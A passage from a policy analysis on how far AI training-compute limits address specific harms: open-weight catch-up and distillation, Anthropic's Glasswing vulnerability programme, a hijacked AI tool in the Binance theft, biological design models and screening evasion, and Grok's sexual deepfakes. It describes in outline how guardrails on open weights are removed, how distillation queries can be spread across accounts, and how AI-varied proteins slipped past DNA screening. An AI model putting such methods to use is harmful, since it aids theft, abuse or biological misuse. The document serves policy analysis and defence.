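| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, most efficient methods | 13 months | 25 months |
| 50-fold | Ho and colleagues, top of the range | 7 months | 14 months |

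Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that existing estimates of this rate differ by an order of magnitude, and that the rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI research could accelerate by itself. Any claim that a compute cap would gain a particular number of months is therefore a guess.

If Mythos Preview took 10^26 FLOP to train, an effective worldwide cap of 10^25 would have delayed its hacking skill by about 15 months, on the central estimate. If it took three times as much compute, the delay would be about seven months longer. These figures assume that methods improve as fast under the cap as without it. They would probably improve more slowly, because developers learn from large training runs, but a secret project could also break the cap. A commenter on backslashN's post about Anthropic's compute concluded that secret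 projects must be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause that relies on monitoring large computing clusters could not last as long.

### Open-weight models and distillation

Without a cap, wide access has come much sooner than 15 months. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models in 2026 have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in general capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

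The lag in hacking seems slightly longer. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the leading closed models. AISI had found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The true gaps may be larger, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests. VnExpress's *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn ước tính* (2026) reports that new tests by the firm Artificial Analysis suggest Chinese open-weight models are weaker than earlier estimates implied.

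A lag of a few months is consistent with a sixfold yearly fall in the compute required, because some open-weight developers have more than a tenth of a frontier company's compute. At that rate, the requirement drops to about 55% of its original level after four months and 35% after seven, so a developer with a third to a half of a frontier company's compute could stay this close through better methods alone. A developer with a tenth would need the full 15 months, or a shortcut.

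The usual shortcut is distillation. The developer of the smaller model (the student) sends the stronger model (the teacher) a large number of questions or tasks. It collects the answers, ideally with the reasoning that led to them, discards the bad ones, and trains the student to predict the rest token by token. This training data contains worked solutions, so the student doesn't have to discover them by trial and error.

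The extra compute can be tiny. If a student with 70 billion parameters learned from 10 billion tokens of a teacher's answers, the training would take

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^9) = 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP

This is less than a thousandth of what Meta used to pretrain its Llama model of that size. The student still needs decent pretraining. It mainly learns skills that the answers demonstrate, so it may imitate a teacher well on common tasks but fail on unusual ones. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation because the teacher's compute contributes to the result but isn't counted in the student's total. A follower with a good teacher could therefore catch up faster than the sixfold rate implies.

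How well a restriction prevents distillation depends heavily on its type. While a training cap holds, nobody can distil a model above it, because no such model exists. Glasswing also made distillation difficult, because outsiders could not query Mythos Preview for two months. Once Fable 5 was on sale, any customer could collect its answers. Its safeguards would have blocked many answers about hacking, but not the ordinary programming and reasoning that hacking requires. Companies can forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, but a careful customer can make violations harder to detect by spreading queries over many accounts.

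If open-weight models trail Mythos Preview by six to seven months, they would reach its level in October or November 2026. If they instead trail the older trend by six to seven months, they would reach that level around May or June 2027, because Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend.

The likely harms change as a capability spreads. While only the developer and a few partners have the model, the main dangers are theft of the weights, misuse by insiders, and accidents in tests. Once the public can buy access, some customers will try to get past the filters, but the company can watch for them and close their accounts. After someone publishes comparable weights, there are many more possible attackers, who can remove the guardrails without anyone seeing what they do. How much damage they can do depends partly on how well everyone else has prepared by then.

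### What a delay is for

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Pilz, Heim and Brown, distinguishes two effects of better training methods. The access effect is that more people can afford any given capability. The performance effect is that the richest developers can apply the same methods with far more compute and reach capabilities that nobody had before. These developers will usually discover a dangerous capability first, and they can warn others and help with defences before it becomes cheap.

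Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, calls the time between a capability's first appearance in frontier models and its spread to cheaper ones an adaptation buffer. In the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, Toner argues that keeping a capability away from everyone would require more and more intrusive controls as the cost of developing it fell, and that governments should expect it to spread and use the buffer to prepare.

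Delaying attackers' access to a new model helps mainly if software makers use the time to fix the flaws it can exploit. Suppose attackers with the model would cause $10 billion of damage a year until those flaws were fixed, and that fixing them takes two years. If attackers get the model immediately, they cause $20 billion of damage. If they get it a year later but the fixing starts now, they cause $10 billion. If the fixing starts only when they get the model, they still cause $20 billion, a year later. In practice, even that delay would help a little, because companies replace some old code anyway.

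A training cap gives defenders time but withholds the strong model that could help them find flaws, whereas Glasswing gave them the model but rather little time. The better choice depends on whether defenders lack help finding flaws or people to fix them.

### What Glasswing's participants fixed

Companies that control their own code made good use of the model. Mozilla fixed all 271 of the Firefox flaws. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release, and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. In the first weeks, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic did not report the total number of these that the partners had fixed.

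The record was much worse for open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by 22 May Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws, rating 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, most of them from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these serious flaws and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were high or critical. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75. The Cloud Security Alliance counts 1,596 flaws of all severities reported and 97 patched.

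Those early numbers are a little unfair, because maintainers conventionally get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and most of that period had not yet passed. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic also acknowledged that maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send its reports more slowly.

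Little had changed by September. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), writing for the vulnerability data company VulnCheck, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger. Total findings had risen to 26,153, but the ledger included only 2,736 of them and listed 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as fixed, a discrepancy Garrity could not explain. On either count, maintainers had fixed less than 2% of the model's findings.

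That percentage makes things look worse than they are because it includes many unchecked or minor findings. Where the ledger gives both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. A fairer measure is the share of flaws fixed among those that Anthropic had reported to maintainers and not withdrawn, which the ledger puts at about 9%.

Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of the findings it checked were real, because the ledger contains more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. That comparison isn't very informative because so few fixes are finished. Withdrawn and duplicate entries make up 9% of the ledger, about what one would expect if Anthropic's claim were right.

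The restriction on release was too short for all this work. Fable 5 went on sale before the 90-day period had run out for even the earliest flaws reported under Glasswing. Its safeguards and the time open-weight developers needed to catch up made the real buffer longer, but by September open-source maintainers had used only a small part of it, and patches protect only the people who install them.

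More time would have helped maintainers, but access to the strongest model was not their main difficulty. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on public sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the faster pace largely to the companies fixing their own code. Volunteers need money and help checking reports, and Glasswing provided little of either. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, compared with up to $100 million in credits. When it expanded the project in June, Anthropic said it would shift its support from finding flaws towards disclosing and fixing them.

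A training restriction therefore partly addresses this harm. It can delay unskilled attackers' access to Mythos-level exploits, perhaps by a year or more if governments enforce it everywhere. But maintainers would not have the model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD during that time, and many would still lack the staff to fix the flaws they already knew about, so paying for repairs is useful with or without a pause.

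### The Binance theft

Some of the most costly hacks don't require an exploit that only a frontier model could write. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. According to Futurism's report on Binance's own investigation, the preparation took months and included fake job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

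How much AI contributed to the theft is in dispute. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in the Jerusalem Post that the hijacked AI tool belonged to the victim, Binance, and was the only new element, and that the other steps needed no AI. The tool's involvement made it easy to present the theft as a new kind of AI attack.

Earlier thefts support much of Segal's argument. The FBI blamed the same group for stealing about $1.5 billion from Bybit, another exchange, in February 2025, more than a year before Mythos Preview. North Korean hackers had also been using fake job offers for years. Segal's argument is strong on how the attackers prepared but less conclusive about the size of the loss. The Binance theft was about four times as large as the Bybit theft, and the hijacked tool may have helped the attackers take more or move faster than they could have by deceiving employees.

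A limit on frontier training would not have addressed the cause of the theft, even if Binance's tool ran on a frontier model. The attackers already had the skills to prepare it, and the weakness was that outsiders could take control of a program with access to important systems. A company can make that mistake with an older model. Although the loss was six times the $1 billion figure in California's SB 53, the law would probably not count the theft as a catastrophe because human hackers directed the operation.

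North Korea will not obey a rule against using AI to steal, so a useful rule would have to apply to the exchanges. It could require them to limit what an AI tool may do without a person's approval, keep the tool away from the keys that control customers' money, and delay unusually large transfers. The delay would also apply to transfers ordered by employees, since attackers who cannot hijack the tool can go back to tricking staff.

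## Small biology models with potentially catastrophic uses

Some of the biology models that worry specialists most were small from the start. Scientists use them to design proteins and genomes for medicine and research, and a few could in principle help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Hacking skill, by contrast, appears first in the largest models and reaches cheaper ones later.

### What Evo 2 and ESM3 do

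A biological design model learns patterns in biological sequences, much as a language model learns patterns in text. Evo 2, which the non-profit Arc Institute released in 2025, takes a string of up to a million DNA letters, each standing for one of four chemical units, and predicts the next letter. Researchers can give it the start of a gene and have it generate the rest. They can also use it to estimate how improbable a mutated gene's sequence is, which helps identify mutations that cause disease.

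ESM3 works with proteins, which are chains of amino acids. The shape a chain folds into largely determines what the protein does. A user supplies part of a description, such as some of the amino acids, a piece of the shape or a keyword for the function, and the model fills in the rest. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, used it to design a fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one.

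Both models produce a computer file. Somebody still has to obtain the DNA, put it into cells and find out whether the design works.

The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual formula, its training took

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) = 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

EvolutionaryScale reported 1.07 × 10^24 for the largest ESM3. The table adds a popular version of ESM-2, an older protein model.

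| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Times smaller than 10^25 | Times smaller than 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | 2.2 × 10^24 | 4.5 | 45 |
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | 1.07 × 10^24 | 9 | 93 |
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | about 4 × 10^21 | 2,600 | 26,000 |

Evo 2 and ESM3 are unusually large for biology models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey of 1,196 models, found that most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Biology models are unlikely to grow past the thresholds soon. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, an earlier Epoch AI survey by Villalobos and Atanasov, found that their size grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly after that. The 2026 survey concludes that the supply and quality of data limit progress more than computing power does.

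Even a much larger Evo would probably fall outside the frontier laws, because they cover only general-purpose models. One criterion for such models in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines is the ability to generate language, images or video, whereas Evo 2 generates DNA.

### Why a small model can do great harm

The case for compute thresholds assumes that a model needs a lot of compute to become dangerous. That is plausible for a chatbot, which has to learn law, programming and several languages as well as biology, but a biological design model learns only one kind of sequence. The harm from a design also depends mostly on the organism. Even a virus with a genome of only a few thousand letters can copy itself and spread far beyond the first person infected.

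*Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, distinguishes between two dangers. Chatbots might help novices do what only trained people can do now, while specialised tools might let trained people do things that nobody can do now, including carrying out deadlier attacks. The paper argues that rules written with chatbots in mind may do little about the specialised tools.

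Developers also have fewer ways to make a design model safe. They can train a chatbot to refuse requests for help with a weapon, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards, points out that biological foundation models have no representation of what a user intends, so they cannot refuse anything. Most of the protection therefore has to come from outside the model.

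### Designed viruses and disguised proteins

In September 2025, King, Driscoll and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported the first working viral genomes designed by AI (*Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*). These viruses infect bacteria and cannot infect people. The researchers started from ΦX174, a well-studied virus with a genome of 5,386 letters, and further trained Evo models on its relatives. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. Some of these outcompeted ΦX174, and a mixture of them overcame resistance to ΦX174 in three strains of bacteria.

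Doctors could use such viruses against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The result is evidence that a model trained with less than 10^25 operations can design a complete, working genome. It is much weaker evidence that someone could use such a model to make a virus that causes human disease, because the genomes of viruses that infect people are often larger and less well understood, the great majority of the designs failed, and the people testing them were experts.

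The other demonstration concerned companies that make DNA to order, many of which compare each order with known dangerous sequences before filling it. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Microsoft researchers led by Bruce Wittmann tested whether AI could disguise a dangerous protein. They used freely available design tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins. The variants had different sequences, but computer models predicted that many would have a similar shape. Four screening programs could not reliably detect them.

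The researchers worked with the programs' makers on repairs before publishing. The repaired programs caught, on average, about 97% of the variants most likely to still work. Nobody made any of the proteins, so it is unknown how many would have been harmful. The remaining 3% is a reason for some caution, since an attacker needs only one design that works. But the repairs required no change to any AI model, which was fortunate because anyone could already download the design tools.

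### The repealed threshold of 10^23

President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, the only compute threshold that a major American rule has set specifically for biology. Companies with a model above it had to report to the government on the model's training, the protection of its weights and the results of its safety tests. The order didn't stop anyone from training or publishing a model.

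ESM3 exceeded the order's lower threshold about 11-fold. Evo 2 would have exceeded it 22-fold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Evo 2's release. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2025) mentions the threshold among several early attempts to write biological risks into AI policy.

No compute threshold has replaced it. California, New York and Illinois adopted the general figure of 10^26 but not the biological one. The nearest thing to a successor is a July 2026 White House policy on high-risk life sciences, which covers research instead of models. The policy calls for monitoring AI dangers, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), and makes researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting on dangerous work.

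Restoring the 10^23-operation reporting threshold would be easy, and the government would learn about the largest biology models, but it would miss most of the others, including the 650-million-parameter ESM-2. According to Epoch AI, other developers have built at least 58 models on the ESM-2 family, more than on any other in its survey. A threshold low enough to cover ESM-2 would also cover much ordinary drug research. Universities produce most of the models in the survey, and few have the staff to handle frontier-style reporting.

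The words "mainly biological" would leave another gap. The order would cover a general model trained on a lot of biology and even more text only if it exceeded 10^26, and many of the strongest models of 2026 apparently do not. MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 would be stricter than any of these rules. If it applied to narrow systems, it would rule out training another Evo 2 or another ESM3, which only slightly exceeds the ceiling, but existing copies of both would remain available.

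### Few biology models have safeguards

Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 3.2% of the 1,196 models it surveyed. The figure was 95% for the frontier language models in the survey and 1.4% for the rest. Epoch AI found documented risk assessments for 2.5% of all the models. Language models extracted most of the data from published papers, but people checked every entry that reported a safeguard. Epoch AI did not assess whether the safeguards work, and the survey provides little information about models that drug companies keep private.

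Many of the models without safeguards are harmless. A tool that predicts whether a small molecule will bind to a cancer protein, for example, may not need safeguards. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, tried to identify the tools that do need them. Their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025) assessed 57 of the most capable tools and put 13 of them (23%) in the category that most urgently needs action. Eight of the 13 were fully open, so anyone could obtain and alter them.

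That share applies only to the advanced tools selected for the index, and the ratings are expert judgements about potential misuse. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), a presentation of the project, gives developing new pathogens and ways around existing countermeasures as examples of that misuse. RAND has since started a follow-up, the *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. A list like this is a better guide for regulators than compute because it is based on what a tool does, but it needs specialists to keep it up to date.

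### Controls on dangerous training data

If data limits what biology models can do, governments could restrict the most dangerous data instead of compute. Some developers already exclude such data from training. Evo 2's training data leaves out viruses that infect people, other animals and plants, and the open-weight version of ESM3 was trained without certain viral sequences.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes an agreed classification of risky data, so that developers do not have to decide alone what to leave out. The most dangerous kinds would be subject to legal and technical controls. Scientists could, for example, analyse some data inside a secure system without taking a copy. The great majority of biological data would stay open. Part of the argument for controlling data is that AI is becoming easier to obtain, while producing new biological data still takes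 money, equipment and expertise.

Filtering hazardous data out of a model's training set has two serious difficulties. If the model's weights are open, someone with the missing data can restore the ability through further training, as Epoch AI notes. A model may also infer part of the missing information from related sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes tests in which ESM3 reconstructed known hazardous proteins from partial information in a large fraction of attempts, even though its developers had filtered the training data.

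Researchers don't yet know how far this kind of inference goes. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* explains that all organisms share ancestry, so a model might learn about one group of viruses from distant relatives. If it can, restricting a few datasets would achieve little. Controls are probably most useful for unpublished measurements, such as how particular mutations change a virus's behaviour, because governments can't take back sequences that have been in public databases for years.

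### Screening DNA orders

Screening applies later, when someone tries to turn a design into physical DNA. It covers designs from Evo 2, a chatbot or a textbook, regardless of a model's size or whether anyone can withdraw it.

The United States adopted a stricter DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more units, verify their customers and report suspicious orders. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening programs and try to defeat them. Under the previous system, suppliers vouched for themselves. Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must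 also refuse any job that an approved program has not cleared.

A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It leaves a large gap because privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals may still buy from any supplier, and no law requires that supplier to screen them. NTI adds that a future president could revise the policy and that NIST's work depends on available funding.

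Congress could close the gap by passing a bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar have introduced. It would require every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers to screen orders, with audits and simulated attacks, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June 2026 open letter in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked for mandatory screening. This is easy for AI companies to support because the duty would fall on other companies. The American DNA manufacturers who signed would bear the cost themselves, although a common rule would also stop less careful competitors from undercutting them.

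An American law would not bind a foreign supplier that sells only abroad. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that the law could still have wide influence, because foreign companies that wanted American customers would have to meet its standards. Screening also has to keep up with AI design, as the Microsoft study found. A program that looks for resemblance to known threats will struggle with a protein unlike any of them.

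The three responses can work together. A universal screening law would reduce the harm most for the least interference with research, but relying on it alone would be a mistake when a single failure could do so much harm. A RAND report from August 2026 recommends protecting biological tools and datasets as well as disrupting access to materials, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) also treats data, tools and DNA synthesis as separate parts of prevention, and adds detection and emergency response.

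### Laboratory skill as the main obstacle

Sceptics think these concerns overstate the importance of design. Making a biological weapon takes practical skill that is hard to learn from a computer, and natural pathogens are dangerous enough without improvement. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts to kill people with anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. Peppin and colleagues reviewed the research on AI and biological risk and found much of it speculative or weak in its methods.

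The best evidence on practical skill comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. About half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

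Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI users succeeded somewhat more often at growing cells (69% against 55%) and tended to get further through the steps of each task. They did no better at assembling DNA, where the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

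The trial cannot rule out a substantial effect from AI, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. In an analysis added afterwards, their best estimate was that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

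Novices gain much more from AI when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a virology troubleshooting test, the average score rose from 5% to 28%. The contrast between the two studies supports the sceptics, since people could get better answers without being able to carry out the work.

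Both studies are limited as guides to the present. The trial used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues advise against treating its results as a worst case. The trial also tested only whether chatbots help beginners, which is one of the two dangers GovAI identifies. Design models are most useful to people who already have practical skill. There are far fewer of these people, and most don't want to hurt anyone, but a lack of skill would not stop those who do. The sceptics' case is therefore a good reason to doubt predictions of attacks by amateurs, but a weaker reason to ignore design models.

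### General models that design proteins

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models can do part of the specialised tools' work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes models that design protein shapes and sequences by reasoning and writing code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five targets. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) attached to their target, including at least one for each of the five, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report.

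Specialised models still supplied the amino-acid sequences for those designs and chose which ones to test. RFdiffusion, a specialised design tool from 2023, achieved 19% in its original study, but that was a separate experiment, so the comparison is rough. GPT-6 did better at redesigning the sequences of existing proteins. When it rewrote the binding parts of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, 128 of 182 versions (70%) attached to their targets. An unreleased OpenAI model also beat RFdiffusion on a computer test of protein design, by 43.7% to 27.8%, but nobody has yet confirmed that result in a laboratory.

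Attaching to a medical target is very different from making a pathogen more dangerous. The results matter for regulation because a general model can come under frontier rules that exclude Evo 2. If GPT-6.2's training took more than 10^26 operations, California's SB 53 requires OpenAI to explain how it tests for expert-level help with biological weapons. OpenAI already runs such tests. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research, includes tests on predicting how coronaviruses enter cells and describes a system that gives access to trusted users.

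General models can also operate the specialised tools for people who don't know how to use them. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol could reproduce published biology models and carry out protein-design work when OpenAI's biological filters were off. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) examines the combination of agents and tools as a separate risk. A frontier developer can block a suspicious request even when the specialised tool would accept any request.

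A halt to frontier training before GPT-6 would have delayed general models that design proteins this well, but a trained biologist could still have run RFdiffusion or Evo 2 directly. Lowering the American threshold to 10^25 FLOP, as Anthropic recommends, would cover more of the general models that can do this work. It would still not cover Evo 2, which was trained with less compute than that and is built for biology rather than general use.

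## Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or sound recording that depicts a real person naked or in a sexual act. Some people make them with a large company's chatbot, as users of the social network X did with Grok in the winter of 2025–26. Others use "nudify" apps and websites, which alter an uploaded photograph to make the person in it appear naked, or run an image model on their own computer. These methods do much the same harm to the victim but use very different systems.

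### Grok's image tool

X users can address Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, in public posts. In late December 2025, they began asking it to edit real photographs of women and children to undress them, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). Grok posted the results on X.

The New York Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made in 11 days and judged 12,995 of them (65%) to be sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share implies about 3 million sexualised images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated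 3 million sexualized images* gives CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children, or one every 41 seconds. That estimate rests on only about 100 images in the sample, so from sampling error alone the true number could be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. It also did not see the original photographs or establish who had consented, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes. Some of the 3 million images may therefore show invented people, or adults who wanted such a picture of themselves. Even if nine-tenths of the images fell into those groups, 300,000 would remain.

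X limited the tool to paying users on about 9 January and restricted it further on 14 January, though the separate Grok app reportedly kept generating undressed images of people. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that still found such images on Grok.

Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation in January. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on the investigation in October.

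The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reviewed the case as of 3 December, when the Commission had not yet reached a decision. X had filed three annual risk reports, and none mentioned Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child abuse material on its platform as a low risk. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, and the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

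The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025 over its blue checkmarks, not sexual deepfakes. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US government now supports X's attempt to have a court annul that fine. A penalty over Grok would probably meet the same resistance.

xAI is very probably a large frontier developer under California's SB 53. The law still misses this harm, because millions of separate humiliations are not a single incident with mass casualties or $1 billion of property damage. The EU's AI Act comes closer, since its definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on fundamental rights. But its duties for the largest models would apply only if the image tool was part of a general-purpose model above the threshold.

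A pause on frontier training in mid-2025 would probably not have helped much, because software that could undress people in photographs already existed. The harm came from how xAI released Grok. Vergnolle argues that the company removed safeguards, or never built them, for speed and edginess, and cites a legal complaint that it lacked "industry-standard guardrails". A deployment licence that covered image tools could have prevented the harm, since a tester would have found the fault by asking Grok to undress someone. Vergnolle also mentions an accusation that xAI trained Grok on child abuse material. If that is true, a rule on training data would address it, but a limit on training compute would not.

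### Nudify apps and downloaded models

Nudify sites require very little from their users. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, describes one that needs only an email address and an ordinary portrait, with the first few images free. The software keeps the face and generates a naked body, and a viewer may not be able to tell that the body is fake.

Operators of nudifier sites don't have to train their own models. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that at least two of the ten most-visited sites send photographs to a model they label as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The biggest sites had more than 38 million visits in October 2026, including 6.3 million from the EU.

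People can also run an open-weight image model at home. Developers train most image models to predict the random noise added to captioned pictures. A trained model can then start from pure noise and gradually turn it into a picture that fits a caption. It can't draw most private individuals by name, because it hasn't learned what they look like.

To add a particular face, someone attaches a small number of new weights to the model and trains only those on photographs of the person, leaving the original weights unchanged. This produces a small file that works with the original model and is easy to share. Hobbyists use the same method for their pets, painting styles and their own faces, so banning it would affect a lot of harmless activity.

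The compute involved is tiny. Even the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft treaty would leave room for another model like the first Stable Diffusion, which took at most 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Adapting such a model takes far less. A fast gaming graphics card performs around 10^14 operations a second, so a whole day of training would come to

10^14 × 86,400 = 8.6 × 10^18 FLOP

This is less than a millionth of the European threshold. A rule set at that level would cover anyone with a good home computer.

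A pause would not remove the copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and the developer cannot remove them either. Stable Diffusion's developer filtered explicit pictures out of the training data for version 2.0, released later in 2022, but anyone who preferred the first version could keep it. A developer can supply a filter with an open-weight model, but the user can delete it. Such safeguards only work while the company runs the model on its own computers, as xAI does with Grok.

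### AI-made images of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British organisation that finds child abuse material online and works to get it removed. In the first half of 2026 it identified 6,310 AI-made still images of child sexual abuse, 40% more than in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which it recorded age and gender, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*.

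| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made still images | about 7,000 (implied) | 4,512 | 6,310 |
| AI-made videos | 13 | 3,443 | no figure |
| Children's reports of faked sexual images of themselves | no figure | 397 | 420 |

The 2024 figure for still images is derived from IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), which counted 8,029 images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. The number of still images apparently fell in 2025 while videos multiplied, so the 40% rise is measured from a low year. Even so, six months of 2026 produced nearly as many still images as all of 2024.

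These figures count only what analysts found, and the true numbers are certainly higher. CCDH estimated that Grok alone produced 23,000 images of children in 11 days, though it used a broader definition. One of its examples was a schoolgirl's selfie that Grok had altered to show her in a bikini. The reports from children come from a British helpline, and CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* points out that some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

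A training restriction might have made the most difference to videos. The IWF's count of AI-generated child sexual abuse videos rose from 13 to 3,443 in one year, presumably because video generators became much better and easier to obtain. Under British law, 65% of these videos fall in the most severe category, compared with 43% of videos made without AI, according to Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*. Halting the training of video models in 2024 could have delayed the increase, but the halt would have had to cover open-weight video models of any size, which none of the frontier proposals was designed to do. A halt now would not affect the models people already have.

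### Removal duties and criminal offences

The main American law on this harm is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act criminalizes knowingly publishing an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, explicitly including images made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this removal duty, which was not yet in effect when Grok was producing thousands of images an hour.

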